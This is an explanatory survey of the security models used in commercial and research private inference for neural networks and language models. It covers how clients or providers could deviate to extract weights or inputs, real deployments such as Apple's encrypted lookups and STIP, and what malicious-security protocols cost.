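# How realistic deviating parties are in commercial private inference

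## What private inference is and how a party can deviate

Private inference is a set of cryptographic techniques that let a client get a prediction from a provider's machine-learning model while the client keeps its input secret and the provider keeps the model's weights secret. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that the model's behaviour depends on. Cryptographers usually call the provider the "server".

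Suppose a hospital wants to use a company's diagnostic model to read a scan. If the hospital uploads the scan, the company sees a patient's data. If the company sends the model instead, the hospital gets the weights, which are what the company sells. In private inference, the two exchange masked or encrypted messages so that the hospital gets its diagnosis without revealing the scan or learning the weights. Medicine is the standard example in this literature, and both *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) and *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) use it.

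When both parties follow the protocol, the weights and the input stay secret, but the protocol still reveals most of the model's architecture. In the two-party setting of *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023), it reveals the type and dimensions of every layer, as well as the mean and standard deviation of the training set. One variant of *CrypTFlow2* (2020), another two-party protocol, hides a little more, such as whether a layer is convolutional or fully connected.

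All of this depends on the messages the two sides send. A party deviates when it sends messages other than those the protocol prescribes. What it could gain by doing so depends on what the messages do.

### One layer, step by step

A neural network alternates between linear steps, which multiply the incoming values by weights and add up the results, and non-linear steps. The most common non-linear step, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Circa* (Ghodsi, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes how Delphi, a two-party protocol on which several later ones build, carries out one such pair of steps.

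All values are whole numbers modulo a large prime p. In additive secret sharing, someone splits a value x between two parties by drawing a random number r and giving r to one party and x − r to the other. These two numbers, called shares, add up to x, but either one alone is random and reveals nothing about x. At the start of a layer with input y, the client holds the share r and the provider holds y − r.

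The linear step has to turn these into shares of Wy, where W is the provider's table of weights. Much of the work happens before the hospital has a scan to send. The client encrypts r with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on numbers while they stay encrypted, and sends the ciphertext over. The provider multiplies it by W, subtracts a random vector s of its own and returns it. The client decrypts and finds Wr − s, and since it does not know s, it cannot work back to W. Once the scan exists, the provider computes W(y − r) + s on unencrypted numbers, which is fast. The two results add up as they should:

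(Wr − s) + (W(y − r) + s) = Wy

For example, let p be 101, the single weight be 3, and the input be 12. If the client holds r = 57, the provider holds 12 − 57, which is 56 modulo 101. If the provider then draws s = 15, the client gets 3 × 57 − 15 = 156, which reduces to 55, and the provider gets 3 × 56 + 15 = 183, which reduces to 82. Neither number alone reveals the result, but their sum is 137, which reduces to 36, or 3 × 12.

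This trick does not work for ReLU, because neither party can tell from its own share whether the number is negative, so Delphi uses a garbled circuit instead. Any computation on bits can be broken down into small gates, each with a table of possible inputs and matching outputs. One party, the provider in Delphi, replaces each possible bit on each wire with a random key, encrypts each table row under the keys for that row's inputs, and sends the encrypted tables to the client. The client holds one key per wire, so it can decrypt exactly one row of each table and work through the circuit without learning the intermediate bits. It gets the keys for its own input bits by oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two strings and the receiver obtains the one it chooses without the sender learning which.

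The circuit adds the two shares, applies ReLU to the sum, and subtracts a fresh random number r′ supplied by the client. The provider receives the masked result and the client keeps r′, so each side again has one share and the next layer can begin. After the last layer, the provider sends its final share to the client, who adds the two shares to get the prediction.

Private inference requires a lot of storage even without protection against deviating parties. Ghodsi and colleagues put the garbled circuit for one ReLU at 17.2 kilobytes, and the client's storage for a single inference on ResNet32, a modest-sized image classifier, at close to 5 gigabytes. Adding that protection increases the overhead, which partly explains why designers have so often left it out.

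### What the security guarantees cover

Cryptographers define a protocol's security by comparing it with an imaginary arrangement. In this "ideal world", described in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018), the hospital gives its scan and the company gives its weights to a third party that nobody can corrupt, who runs the model and gives the hospital the result. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing in it that they could not achieve in the ideal world. To prove this, cryptographers construct a simulator, an algorithm that has only the information the corrupted party would have in the ideal world, yet produces a record of the exchange that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. Because the simulator can produce such a record without access to the secret, the real record cannot contain the secret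 in usable form.

**Semi-honest security** protects against parties who follow the protocol but keep and study every message. Formally, for every choice of inputs, a simulator given only the corrupted party's input and output can reproduce everything that party sees. The proof no longer applies once a party sends a wrong message, though not every wrong message does damage. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek defend the model because it is far from trivial to achieve and because it fits a partner who behaves well today but cannot promise that nobody will break into its stored records later. *CrypTFlow2*, like all earlier two-party work on neural networks, covered only semi-honest parties.

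**Malicious security** holds whatever a corrupted party sends. For every strategy that party might use, a simulator must be able to choose an input for it, give that input to the trusted third party, and reproduce both what the corrupted party sees and what the honest party outputs. The simulator must choose the input because a corrupted party has no "true" one, so even this guarantee lets each party use any input it likes. A party may also stop early, since no two-party protocol can force it to send its last message. The definition therefore allows aborts, provided that whether the honest party aborts does not depend on its own secret input.

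Covert security lies between these two. Under it, a party can cheat but has a stated chance of being caught. Two other definitions each protect against only one side.

**Client-malicious security** protects against any behaviour by the client but assumes that the provider follows the protocol. Xu and colleagues' formal definition requires one simulator for a client who behaves arbitrarily and another for a provider who follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. The definition doesn't cover a provider who deviates, so the privacy of the hospital's scan and the correctness of its diagnosis both depend on the company's good conduct. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) introduced this model. The reasoning, given in its conference slides, is that there is only one provider, while the clients are many, have various incentives and can easily stay anonymous.

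Protocols of this type use a kind of checksum to detect a client that alters its shares. The provider picks a secret number α, and the parties hold shares of αx alongside the shares of x. A client who wants to shift x by some amount β must also shift αx by αβ, but it does not know α. Xu and colleagues show that its chance of avoiding detection is at most about one in p.

**Server-malicious security** is the reverse. It holds against any behaviour by the provider as long as the client follows the protocol, but it does not protect the weights from a client who deviates. Dong and colleagues set two separate requirements for it. The provider's view must be reproducible without the client's input, and the answer must be correct except with negligible probability. They also add a requirement of their own, that the model meet an accuracy threshold.

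### What each side could gain

A client who deviates is trying to learn the model's weights. In protocols like Delphi, the client handles a share of the intermediate values at every layer, and nothing ensures that the share it passes on is consistent with the one it received. The client can therefore alter its shares to stop the non-linear steps from erasing information about the previous layer. The remaining computation behaves like a system of linear equations whose unknowns are the weights.

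Lehmkuhl and colleagues found that such a client needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that only submits queries and reads the answers. According to the slides, it also recovers the weights exactly, while the other attack approximates them. That result led Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022) to build a faster client-malicious protocol, described in *SIMC*. The result also conflicts with a remark by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, that when a participant deviates the inference may fail but the data stay private. This is true of their example, a party that refuses to send data, but a party that sends altered data is much more dangerous and may let the inference run to the end.

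The provider may deviate to learn about the scan or only to save money. In Delphi, the provider builds the garbled circuits, and the client cannot see what they compute. If a circuit left out the client's mask r′, the provider would receive the layer's true output and, because it knows the weights, could infer a good deal about the input. A provider that only wants to save money can return an answer that costs little or nothing to produce. Dong and colleagues mention a server that sends back random results.

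The commercially more plausible way for a provider to save money is to promise its best model and run a cheaper one, while following the protocol exactly. Malicious security permits this because the weights are the provider's input, and every party may choose its own input. As Dong and colleagues stress, a maliciously secure protocol cannot force the provider to use a high-quality model.

A proof of correct computation is also not enough by itself. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) examines zero-knowledge proofs for language models, which let a client verify that a computation was correct without seeing the weights. Such a proof shows that the output came from whatever weights the provider committed to, but not that those weights belong to the advertised model or how much computing went into the answer.

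Dong and colleagues address this by testing the provider's answers. The client makes several copies of each real query, adds public samples whose correct labels it already knows, shuffles everything and submits the batch. A poor model fails on the public samples. A provider who wants to falsify the answer to one real query has to change the answers to all its copies in the same way and leave the other answers alone, without knowing which is which. With three copies of one query and three public samples, their formula gives the provider a one in twenty chance of succeeding, and larger batches make that chance negligible.

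However, the test checks only answers. For the privacy of the input, the proof in *Fusion* relies on the simulator of the underlying semi-honest protocol. That does not seem to cover a provider who extracts information about the scan and still returns the right diagnosis.

### Curiosity and extraction within the rules

A party can also learn forbidden information without deviating, for example by sending exactly what it should and analysing what it receives. Semi-honest security is designed to prevent this, and does so when a protocol has a valid proof. Some designs give up part of that protection for speed. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes how repeated, permitted queries can expose the weights when a protocol relies on shuffling to hide intermediate values.

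The other is black-box extraction, which means copying a model, or its abilities, from its answers to permitted queries. A client sends many inputs, collects the predictions and trains its own model on the pairs. No level of protocol security prevents this, because security means only that the real protocol is no worse than the ideal world, where the client also receives a prediction for every input it submits. *Joint Linear and Nonlinear Computation across Functions* (2022), which presents a semi-honest protocol, therefore excludes attacks "based purely on the inference results" and refers readers to separate techniques such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise.

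*AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on military command systems and critical infrastructure, criticises most of those separate defences for assuming a single attacking client. Private inference adds another difficulty, because a provider that cannot see the queries cannot search them for suspicious patterns.

A client who wants a copy of the model always has a way to make one without deviating from the protocol. Deviating lets the client make a more exact copy with fewer queries, and client-malicious security can remove only that advantage.

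| Who | Aim | Means | Does it break the protocol? | Guarantee that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The weights | Altered shares between layers | Yes | Client-malicious or malicious |
| Client | A copy of the model's abilities | Many permitted queries | No | None |
| Provider | The input | Wrongly built circuits or altered replies | Yes | Server-malicious or malicious |
| Provider | Lower costs | Wrong or random answers | Yes | Server-malicious or malicious |
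| Provider | Lower costs | A cheaper model, run correctly | No | None, without a separate test of the model |
| Either | The other side's secret | Study of the messages it receives | No | Semi-honest or stronger |

### How the architecture changes the threat

In the protocols in the table, both sides work through every layer together. Fully homomorphic encryption removes this interaction. The hospital encrypts its scan and sends one ciphertext, and the company runs the entire model on it and returns one ciphertext that only the hospital can decrypt. The attack in *Muse* does not apply because the client never holds a share of an intermediate layer. The returned ciphertext must still not reveal more about the weights than the answer itself does. *vFHE* (2023) lists this as function privacy, a goal separate from data privacy and the integrity of the result.

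In this design, a deviating provider can corrupt the answer by running the wrong function or encrypting nonsense, and plain homomorphic encryption gives the hospital no way to detect this. The provider still cannot read the scan, because it does not have the secret key and running a wrong computation does not reveal it.

That reassurance holds only as long as the provider learns nothing about what happens after decryption. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) points out that a malicious server can alter its reply, observe how the client reacts, and recover the key after enough such observations. It calls all state-of-the-art schemes insecure against a malicious server in this setting and proposes attested hardware as the solution. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) also places key recovery outside the semi-honest assumption that these schemes rely on. It adds that existing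 definitions of integrity for encrypted computation do not rule out such attacks, though a client can easily detect the simplest of them.

How much this matters in practice depends on what the client does after receiving the result. The provider learns little from a hospital that decrypts the result, files it and stays silent, but it learns more from software that automatically reports a failed decryption or resends the query. The condition on aborts in the definition of malicious security forbids such a reaction because it would make the honest party's visible behaviour depend on its secret.

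Other designs add a third party. Li and colleagues describe transformer protocols based on replicated secret sharing, in which each of three parties holds overlapping shares of every value. This makes multiplication much more efficient, but any two parties can break the security by colluding, so the design requires an honest majority. Two colluding parties could secretly copy their shares to each other without altering any protocol message, so no check inside the protocol would detect it.

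A milder version keeps two computing parties and adds a dealer who hands out random numbers a, b and c with ab = c, which the parties use to multiply masked values. The dealer never sees the data, but if it passes its numbers to one of the parties, that party can remove the masks, so the hospital's privacy depends on how independent the dealer is from the company that runs the model.

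## Who offers private inference and what they assume about the parties

Apple uses homomorphic encryption in features that run on over a billion devices, according to a conference talk by two of its engineers, Rishi and Mughees (2025), *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*. These features recognise landmarks in photos, identify callers and show company details beside business emails. Apple also uses the technique to check whether parental controls should block a web page. In each case, the device looks something up in a database without revealing the query to the server. None of these features runs a secret model on the server, so they count as private inference only in a loose sense.

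### Apple's private lookups

Enhanced Visual Search, which identifies landmarks in photos, comes closest to private inference because it uses neural networks. A model on the phone finds the part of a photo that may show a landmark and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images get similar lists. The phone rounds these numbers to eight bits, encrypts them and sends them to Apple. Apple's server multiplies the encrypted embedding by the embeddings of known landmarks to produce similarity scores it cannot read, then returns the scores with the landmarks' names. The phone decrypts the scores, and a second model on the phone picks the best match.

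Both models therefore run on the user's own device, and the server contributes only an index of landmarks. The protocol, which Asi, Boemer and colleagues describe in *Wally* (2024), is meant to keep the client's queries private but not the server's index. In a simpler version, the server sends the phone every embedding in the relevant part of the index. The designers switched to encrypted scores to save bandwidth, not to keep the embeddings secret. A client who deviates here has no weights to steal, so the attack that motivated client-malicious security does not apply.

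The user's privacy depends on more than the encryption. Apple divides the index into clusters of similar landmarks, and the phone sends its choice of cluster to the server unencrypted. The server then doesn't have to search the whole index for every query, but the choice of cluster reveals roughly what the photo shows. Apple therefore routes queries through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address. Each phone also mixes in fake queries for random clusters so the server cannot tell which requests are real.

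Asi and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol and does not collude with the relay. They argue that many services depend on such relays, so a relay operator has a strong economic reason not to favour any one service. If the server and relay did collude, they could work out which clusters each phone had asked about, although the fake queries would partly obscure this and the embeddings would stay encrypted.

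Clients are trusted less than that. A client can deviate by leaving out its fake queries, which weakens everyone else's privacy. To tolerate a fraction α of cheating clients, the honest ones multiply their fake queries by 1/(1 − α), which is about 11% more when α is 10%. This adds little overhead, but it requires a reliable upper limit on α. A provider that could create fake clients in bulk might exceed any limit the designers had chosen.

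The fake queries provide differential privacy, and two numbers, ε and δ, set its strength. Apple gives ε as 0.8, so one user's photo library can change the probability of anything the server observes by a factor of at most about 2.2, apart from a small allowance for failure, δ. Apple's article gives δ as one in a million, but Rishi and Mughees give it as one in a billion. The benchmarks in *Wally* use a stricter ε of 0.1, for a factor of about 1.1.

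A server that deviates by altering its encrypted replies can sometimes learn from how the client reacts. Apple would have little to observe in Enhanced Visual Search, because the landmark names arrive with the scores and the phone only adds the label to the photo's local data. *Wally* also includes a variant for larger records, in which the phone sends a second query to the cluster that contained the best match. A server that falsified the scores could influence that query, though the relay would still hide who sent it.

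A dishonest Apple could get the photo more easily by making the phone's software send it, since Apple writes that software. Apple has published the server's encryption library and makes the device's cryptographic code available for inspection. This helps outsiders check the mathematics, but users still have to trust Apple because it supplies both the device and the server.

Live Caller ID Lookup splits those roles between Apple, which supplies the phone's software, and an outside company such as Truecaller, which runs the server that recognises spam numbers. The phone uses private information retrieval, which fetches an entry from a database without revealing which one. According to Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy*, requests pass through two relays run by different parties and carry anonymous tokens, which prove that the user has registered without identifying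 them. The outside company's app takes part only in the initial registration and never sees the numbers the phone looks up.

A caller-identification company that wanted its users' call records would have to break the protocol or its anonymity protections, because the company does not control the software that makes the query. Apple's description includes no check that the server returns the right record. Such a check would achieve little here, since a company that wanted to label an honest caller as spam could put a false entry in its own database.

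Apple's *Verify identity and establish trust* invites outside developers to use the same relays, tokens and private lookups for filtering web addresses. Sunscreen, which develops homomorphic encryption software, says in its blog post *Private Lookups* that lookups also dominate the wider use of homomorphic encryption and are the main reason it has reached hundreds of millions of users.

### A language model protected by shuffling

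STIP does put a large language model on the server, but it replaces standard cryptography with something weaker. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STIP*, report running it for three months on a commercial cloud, where their own 70-billion-parameter model answered questions about private documents. It processed more than 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and took 12% longer than the unprotected version. This was real use but on a small scale, at a little over a million tokens a day, or roughly a thousand exchanges of a thousand tokens each.

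The design has three parties: a developer who owns the weights, a cloud company that runs the model, and a user who supplies the input. The developer secretly shuffles the weights before giving them to the cloud, and tells the user how to shuffle the input to match. For example, if one token's embedding is (5, 2, 9) and the weights are (1, 4, 3), multiplying them in pairs and adding gives 5 + 8 + 27 = 40. After shuffling, the user sends (9, 5, 2) and the cloud holds (3, 1, 4), so the sum is still 27 + 5 + 8 = 40.

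In matrix form, the user replaces an embedding x with xπ, where π is a permutation matrix, which reorders numbers without changing them. The developer replaces the weights W with πᵀW, where πᵀ reverses the reordering. The cloud then computes

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

The full system also shuffles the columns of W with further permutations that only the developer knows. The cloud never sees the weights in their original order, and the user unshuffles the final output to get exactly the answer the unprotected model would give.

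Yuan and colleagues assume that all three parties follow the protocol and that the developer and the cloud do not collude. They acknowledge that such collusion could expose the user's input, but rule it out because the developer wants to keep its weights from the cloud. This gives the developer no reason to protect the user's input. It could disclose the input permutation and still keep the other permutations that protect most of the model. The developer is also the cloud's customer, and customers can often read what arrives at the machines they rent. If the developer can read the shuffled inputs, it can recover the originals because it knows the permutation.

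Even without collusion, the guarantee is "weaker than absolute cryptographic secrecy", according to its designers. They prove a limit on the statistical correlation between the original data and the shuffled data, but the original may still be recoverable when the correlation is low. Shuffling changes the order of the numbers but not their values, so someone who knows the embedding of every token can sort the numbers in each one, sort the numbers the user sent, and look for a match.

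Ritual's *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a company research post, presents an attack on permutation-based schemes that recovers almost all of the text within minutes when the weights are public. It lists STIP among these schemes. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) also concludes that STIP's security collapses for open-source models.

The model in the three-month trial was proprietary, which rules out the easiest version of the attack, but STIP's basic design puts the table of embeddings on every user's device. A cloud operator that signed up as a user would get the table and could try the sorting method on other users' inputs. Yuan and colleagues consider a cloud that poses as a user, and suggest giving different groups of users different permutations. The trial used ten. Using several permutations protects against a cloud that learns one group's permutation, but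 not against sorting, which undoes all ten equally well. A version of STIP that uses a hardware enclave, a protected area inside a processor, keeps the table from the user but requires trusting the hardware.

The team also reports no known privacy incidents in the trial. This is weak evidence, because users would have no way to notice if a cloud operator copied the shuffled inputs and decoded them elsewhere.

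### What toolkits and research papers assume

Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, offers SecretFlow, a toolkit for computing on private data that lets whoever deploys it choose the protocol. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SecretFlow-SPU*, explain that the whole system has the threat model of the chosen protocol. Their experiments compare speeds for training small image classifiers, so they show what the software can do but are not evidence of a commercial inference service.

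The protocols in SecretFlow's technical documentation, *SPU (Secure Processing Unit)*, are semi-honest. Cheetah needs only two parties. ABY3 needs three, a majority of whom must be honest. Semi2k relies on a trusted dealer. By default, one of the participants acts as the dealer, and the documentation warns that this setting is for debugging only. A company could therefore run a protocol with a sound security proof and still get no protection because it left the default unchanged.

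Li and colleagues mention Pyte.ai and Hugging Face's Private Hub as signs that private inference has practical potential, but don't give either platform's threat model or scale. They also say semi-honest security suits parties who already have some basic trust in each other. That description fits two companies with a contract better than a public service open to anonymous users.

Researchers nevertheless usually assume semi-honest parties. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026 for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Of these, 55 assumed semi-honest parties, four addressed malicious ones and three were unclear. To check their records, they had a language model extract the same information without seeing the first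 answers. The two sets agreed 87% to 98% of the time on the most important fields, including the threat model.

Systems labelled "semi-honest" differ greatly in who has to be trusted. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 possible pairs of systems and found that 1,422 pairs conflicted on either the assumed behaviour or the arrangement of the parties. Both systems are semi-honest in 1,485 of the pairs. Even if every other pair conflicted, more than 1,000 of these semi-honest pairs would have to conflict on the arrangement alone, such as whether the protocol needs an independent helper.

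These counts describe research papers, and commercial services differ from them in what they try to protect. In the survey, 49 of the 62 systems are designed to hide both the input and the weights. Apple's features hide only the query. STIP is designed to hide both, but through shuffling. Model size helps explain the difference. The largest model run by any of the conventional cryptographic systems had 13 billion parameters, a record from 2024, while the largest production models exceed a trillion. STIP's 70-billion-parameter model is more than five times as large as that record because STIP avoids the computationally intensive cryptography.

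### Where companies did pay for protection

Some commercial secure computation uses malicious rather than semi-honest security. Companies that safeguard cryptocurrency often split a signing key among several machines, which approve payments together without assembling the key in one place. Their protocols generally provide malicious security, mainly to guard against an intruder who takes over one machine and sends whatever messages might expose the rest of the key, rather than against a dishonest business partner. Someone who steals the key can empty the account, and nobody can reverse the payments. The computation is also small, because it produces a single signature instead of passing an input through every layer of a neural network.

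Prio, a system for private browser statistics that Mozilla has tested in Firefox, requires more trust in the servers than in the browsers. Each browser splits a piece of usage data into shares and sends them to separate servers, which add up everyone's shares to get a total. The browser must also prove that its hidden value is allowed, because otherwise a single browser could report a million visits to a page and ruin the count. The data stay private as long as one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if all the servers follow the protocol.

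Google's Private Join and Compute lets two companies work out, for example, how much the people who saw an advertisement went on to spend, without showing each other their customer lists. Its protocol is semi-honest, and Google warns that a participant who deviates from it might learn more than it should. The participants are usually identified businesses that have agreed to work together, and each would risk a commercial relationship by deviating.

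Who would likely be harmed, how much they could lose, and whether the participants know each other all seem to matter. But the amount of computation the extra checks require also differs between these cases, so they cannot show which consideration was decisive. A private inference service that accepts anyone as a client resembles browser statistics in that the operators cannot vouch for the participants. A hospital buying diagnoses under contract is closer to the advertiser. Neither inference provider has a computation small enough for the extra checks to add little work, as key custody and browser statistics do.

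## What protection against deviating parties costs

Muse, the first client-malicious protocol for private inference, sends 1.4 times as much data as Delphi while answering a query and 20 times as much beforehand. Published overheads for this kind of protection vary widely, partly because they use different baselines. Some compare a protocol with a semi-honest one of similar design, which measures the overhead of the protection, while others compare it with an older protocol that already protected against deviating parties, which measures progress. A new protocol can therefore be fifty times faster than its predecessor and still several times slower than a semi-honest one.

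### Why the checks are expensive

Most of the overhead comes from the checksums that expose altered shares. Every hidden value x has a checksum αx, where α is the provider's secret number. Cryptographers call this checksum a message authentication code, or MAC.

The tags roughly double the work in linear layers, as Fang, Zheng and Gu explain in *CRISP* (2026). The provider multiplies its weights by the encrypted values to get Wx, then needs a second encrypted multiplication to get αWx.

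Protection adds more overhead to non-linear layers. ReLU can change x, so the old tag no longer matches and the parties need a new one for the output. A garbled circuit works on single bits, so multiplying an output by α takes thousands of gates. The client also gets the keys for its input bits by oblivious transfer, which cannot check that those bits match the share the client is supposed to use. Lehmkuhl and colleagues added a step to Muse that releases the keys only if the client's tag is valid.

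Xu and colleagues give the number of bits that Muse sends for one ReLU as

2dλ + 190κλ + 232κ²

where d is the number of costly gates in the circuit, λ is the length of a key and κ is the length of the numbers. The first term is the garbled circuit itself, and the other two come mostly from the tags and checks. With typical values of λ = 128 and κ = 44, those two terms come to about 190 kilobytes, roughly eleven times the size of Delphi's whole garbled circuit for a ReLU.

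*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts about 173,000 ReLUs in a seven-layer classifier for the small photos of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark dataset in this field. At 190 kilobytes per ReLU, the tags and checks would add about 33 gigabytes for every photo.

### From Muse to CRISP

Muse does most of this work in preprocessing, before the client has an input. According to Lehmkuhl and colleagues, its online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of the equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. But Xu and colleagues report that Muse uses at least 15 times the resources Delphi does, and Fang and colleagues give a figure of about 15 times.

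The slides for Muse largely explain the difference. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Muse's preprocessing takes about 2.2 times as long as Delphi's but sends 20 times as much data. Delphi also sends its garbled circuits in preprocessing, so it is plausible that Muse sends at least 15 times as much data in total. Both later papers also apply the figure of 15 to computation, which is hard to reconcile with each phase taking about 2.2 times as long. It is more accurate to say that Muse takes about twice as long as Delphi and sends 15 to 20 times as much data, on a network fast enough to carry that data. On a slow connection, the time ratio would rise towards the data ratio.

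A provider can run the preprocessing overnight, but each query needs new masks and garbled circuits. A figure for the online phase alone therefore omits most of the computation and communication.

Muse is also 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that protect against malicious clients. The baseline in the slides is Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol that protects both sides, so some of the gain may come from trusting the provider.

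A year later, Chandran and colleagues removed most of the extra data in SIMC by taking the multiplication by α out of the garbled circuit. Each output bit already has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The provider uses each key to encrypt what that bit value would contribute to the output and its tag. The client can decrypt only the contribution for the bit's actual value, and the parties add up the contributions for all the bits to get their shares.

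This change reduces the last two terms of the formula to 4κλ + 6κ², or about 4 kilobytes instead of 190. Overall, SIMC sends 23 to 29 times less data than Muse and runs up to 11.4 times faster. Chandran and colleagues also report that it beat the best semi-honest system of the time, but that system had a different design, so the result doesn't show that the protection adds no overhead. A version of SIMC without tags would presumably be faster, since its linear layers would do about half the work.

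SIMC 2.0, by Xu and colleagues, runs 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC on several larger image models. It uses the garbled circuit only to check whether x is positive, then multiplies x by the resulting 1 or 0 in a more efficient step outside the circuit, which shrinks the circuit by about two thirds. SIMC 2.0 also rearranges the encrypted matrix multiplications to avoid rotations, which move numbers between positions inside a ciphertext and are the slowest operation.

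CRISP avoids the second multiplication in linear layers by storing the value and its tag in one complex number. If x is 12 and α is 5, the client's encrypted number is 12 + 60i. Multiplying it by a weight of 3 gives 36 + 180i, and the imaginary part is still five times the real part. For ReLU, CRISP replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which gives each party a key for computing its own share of a function's output. The parties exchange their shares of x with a random mask added, and then each works alone. With 32-bit numbers, the exchange takes 64 bits per ReLU.

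Fang and colleagues report up to 94% less communication and up to 43% less latency than SIMC in the online phase, but the two figures come from different networks. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, communication fell by 94%, from 2,244 to 136 megabytes, and latency fell by 35%, from 34.5 to 22.4 seconds. The 43% figure comes from a two-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. The experiments do not include SIMC 2.0, whose reported speed-up over SIMC is larger, although on other models.

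CRISP's preprocessing also depends on someone generating the function keys correctly. Fang and colleagues suggest using a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party or an additional maliciously secure protocol between the two parties. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, they measured 78 megabytes of preprocessing data, or about 450 bytes per ReLU. That seems enough to deliver finished keys but too little for two parties who distrust each other to generate them together. Without a dealer, CRISP would probably lose part of its advantage.

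The same paper describes a weakness in SIMC when engineers combine it with certain optimisations of garbled circuits. SIMC attaches a marker to each key to show the client which ciphertext to open. Reusable garbled circuits process several inputs with the same keys, so a marker keeps the same meaning from one query to the next. The client can then work out the inputs and outputs of each non-linear layer and recover the weights between these layers by linear regression. In a test on one layer, the mean squared error of the recovered weights stayed below 0.0001. The weakness affects modified versions of SIMC, whereas its security proof covers the basic protocol without reusable circuits.

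CRISP leaves out one of the two checks in the scheme it builds on, because Fang and colleagues consider the attack it guards against very unlikely to matter in a neural network. This argument is weaker than a proof of security against every possible client.

### Protection against the provider

Fusion runs an ordinary semi-honest protocol, without tags, on every copied query and public sample in the client's batch. Its overhead over that protocol is therefore roughly the number of runs per useful answer. One query with three copies and three public samples takes six runs. A batch of 32 queries with three copies each and 30 public samples would take 126 runs, or about four per answer.

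Dong and colleagues nevertheless report that Fusion runs ResNet50, a standard image classifier, in 8.7 minutes using 10.1 gibibytes, which is 1.18 times faster than CrypTFlow2, a semi-honest protocol from 2020. Since Fusion repeats every query, its advantage presumably comes from running a faster semi-honest protocol underneath, and it would be slower than that protocol.

Chen and colleagues show how a provider could steal the input and still pass all of Fusion's tests:

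1. The provider builds a garbled circuit in which both keys for each bit of the client's mask stand for 0. The layer's output comes back to the provider unmasked.
2. The provider finishes the inference on its own, using ordinary arithmetic, and obtains the correct answer z.
3. In the last linear layer, the provider replaces its weights with zeros, so the two final shares add up to 0. It then adds z to its own share.

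The client adds the shares and gets z, exactly as it would from an honest provider.

Conan prevents this by swapping the roles. The client builds the garbled circuits and the provider evaluates them, because a party that only evaluates a circuit cannot change what the circuit computes. The client also holds the secret number used to compute the tags. Before the first query, the provider commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that it reaches the promised accuracy on test data the client has chosen. This one-time step takes less than 75 seconds.

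Each query then takes 11.4 seconds on the handwritten digits and 75.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 over a wide-area network. Conan is 17 to 67 times faster than Overdrive, even though Overdrive used eight processor threads and Conan used one. Chen and colleagues do not measure a semi-honest version, so these figures do not show how much time the protection adds.

Conan can be roughly compared with client-malicious protocols because they use the same CIFAR-10 network. On a local network, Conan took about 44 seconds, while SIMC took 67 seconds for both phases in tests by Fang and colleagues. The machines differed, but protection seems to take the same order of time whichever side needs it. Conan gives more of the work to the client, which builds the circuits and handles much of the encryption, so it would suit a hospital's server better than a phone.

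### Transformers and the third server

Transformers make the checks harder because they need exponentials, divisions and square roots as well as simple comparisons. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents the first three-server protocol with malicious security that runs BERT and GPT-2, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. The paper also reports results for the protocol with its checks removed, which gives an unusually clean measure of the checks' overhead. The table shows the results for BERT on a local network with a 128-token input, alongside those for BumbleBee, a semi-honest protocol that needs only two parties.

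| Protocol | Online time | Preprocessing time | Online data | Preprocessing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee, semi-honest | 185 s | None | 6.4 GB | None |
| Mosformer without checks | 20 s | 323 s | 1.2 GB | 40.4 GB |
| Mosformer with checks | 59 s | 548 s | 4.6 GB | 67.4 GB |

In the online phase, the checks triple the time and quadruple the data. Over both phases, they increase time by a factor of only 1.8 and data by a factor of 1.7, because preprocessing takes a lot of time and data even without checks. For GPT-2, the online factors are 4 for time and nearly 7 for data, but the factor over both phases is again about 1.8.

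Cheng and colleagues stress that Mosformer, even with its checks against deviating parties, is faster in the online phase than semi-honest systems such as BumbleBee. When preprocessing is included, BumbleBee takes less than a third of Mosformer's time and sends about an eleventh as much data.

Mosformer also relies on a third server. The client and the model's owner split their secrets among three servers, at most one of which may deviate. To compare two numbers, each pair of servers does the calculation with keys from the remaining server. At least one pair is honest, so a single cheating server cannot corrupt all the results consistently, and a final check on the tags exposes it. As in other designs of this kind, the protection fails if two servers collude.

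Privformer, a three-server protocol from 2023 with checks against deviating parties, was about five times slower than the semi-honest Ditto on a basic transformer. Comparisons took between half and more than 80% of its running time. Mosformer is up to 5.3 times faster than Privformer.

Cheng and colleagues describe two-party malicious security for transformers as an open challenge. *Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also adds a party, a helper, to make malicious security more efficient. A provider that wants this efficiency has to find outside operators and persuade its clients that those operators are independent.

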